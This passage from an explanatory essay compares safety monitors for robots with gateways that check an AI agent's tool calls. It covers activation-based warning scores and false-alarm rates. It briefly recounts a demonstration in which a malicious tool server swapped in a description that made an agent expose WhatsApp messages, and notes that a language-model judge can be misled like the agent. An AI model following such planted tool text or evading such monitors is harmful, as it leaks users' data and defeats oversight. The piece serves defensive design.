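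A robot's monitor can also be more independent than a tool-call gateway. A laser scanner measures the aisle whether or not the camera's neural network works. A gateway can run on its own computer with fixed rules, but much of its information comes from the servers it checks. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server gave a harmless tool description at installation and later replaced it with one that made the client expose WhatsApp messages. Microsoft's gateway compares tool schemas with a stored baseline to detect changes. If a gateway uses a second language model to judge calls, text that misleads the agent may mislead that model too. Fixed rules and a direct connection to the order database avoid that shared weakness.

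### Signals from inside the model

A call to read a customer's address looks the same whether the agent is preparing a parcel or about to leak the address. The model's activations might help distinguish the two cases, as some failure detectors for robot policies use activations to predict mistakes.

MCP has no standard field for a score based on activations. A developer could add one to a request's metadata under a private name, but off-the-shelf software would not be able to use it. Only someone with access to the running model can calculate the score, so if the warehouse uses a model over the internet, it has to rely on the model's provider for the score and an explanation of what it means.

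The ROS 2 proposal by Lee and colleagues allows for such a signal. In their example, the policy publishes a score for how unfamiliar its situation is, and the middleware switches to the fallback controller when the score exceeds 0.7. That threshold would have to be recalibrated for each policy, like the confidence scores of object detectors. The policy also reports its own score, so a fault could affect both its commands and the warning about them.

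An unreliable signal is easier to use on tool calls than on a moving robot, because there are fewer checks and more time to respond. A gateway could send calls with high scores to a person for approval and still apply its ordinary rules to the rest. If the monitor raised false alarms on 1% of checks, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would need about two extra approvals a day. At the same rate, a monitor that checked the vehicle's detector ten times a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour.
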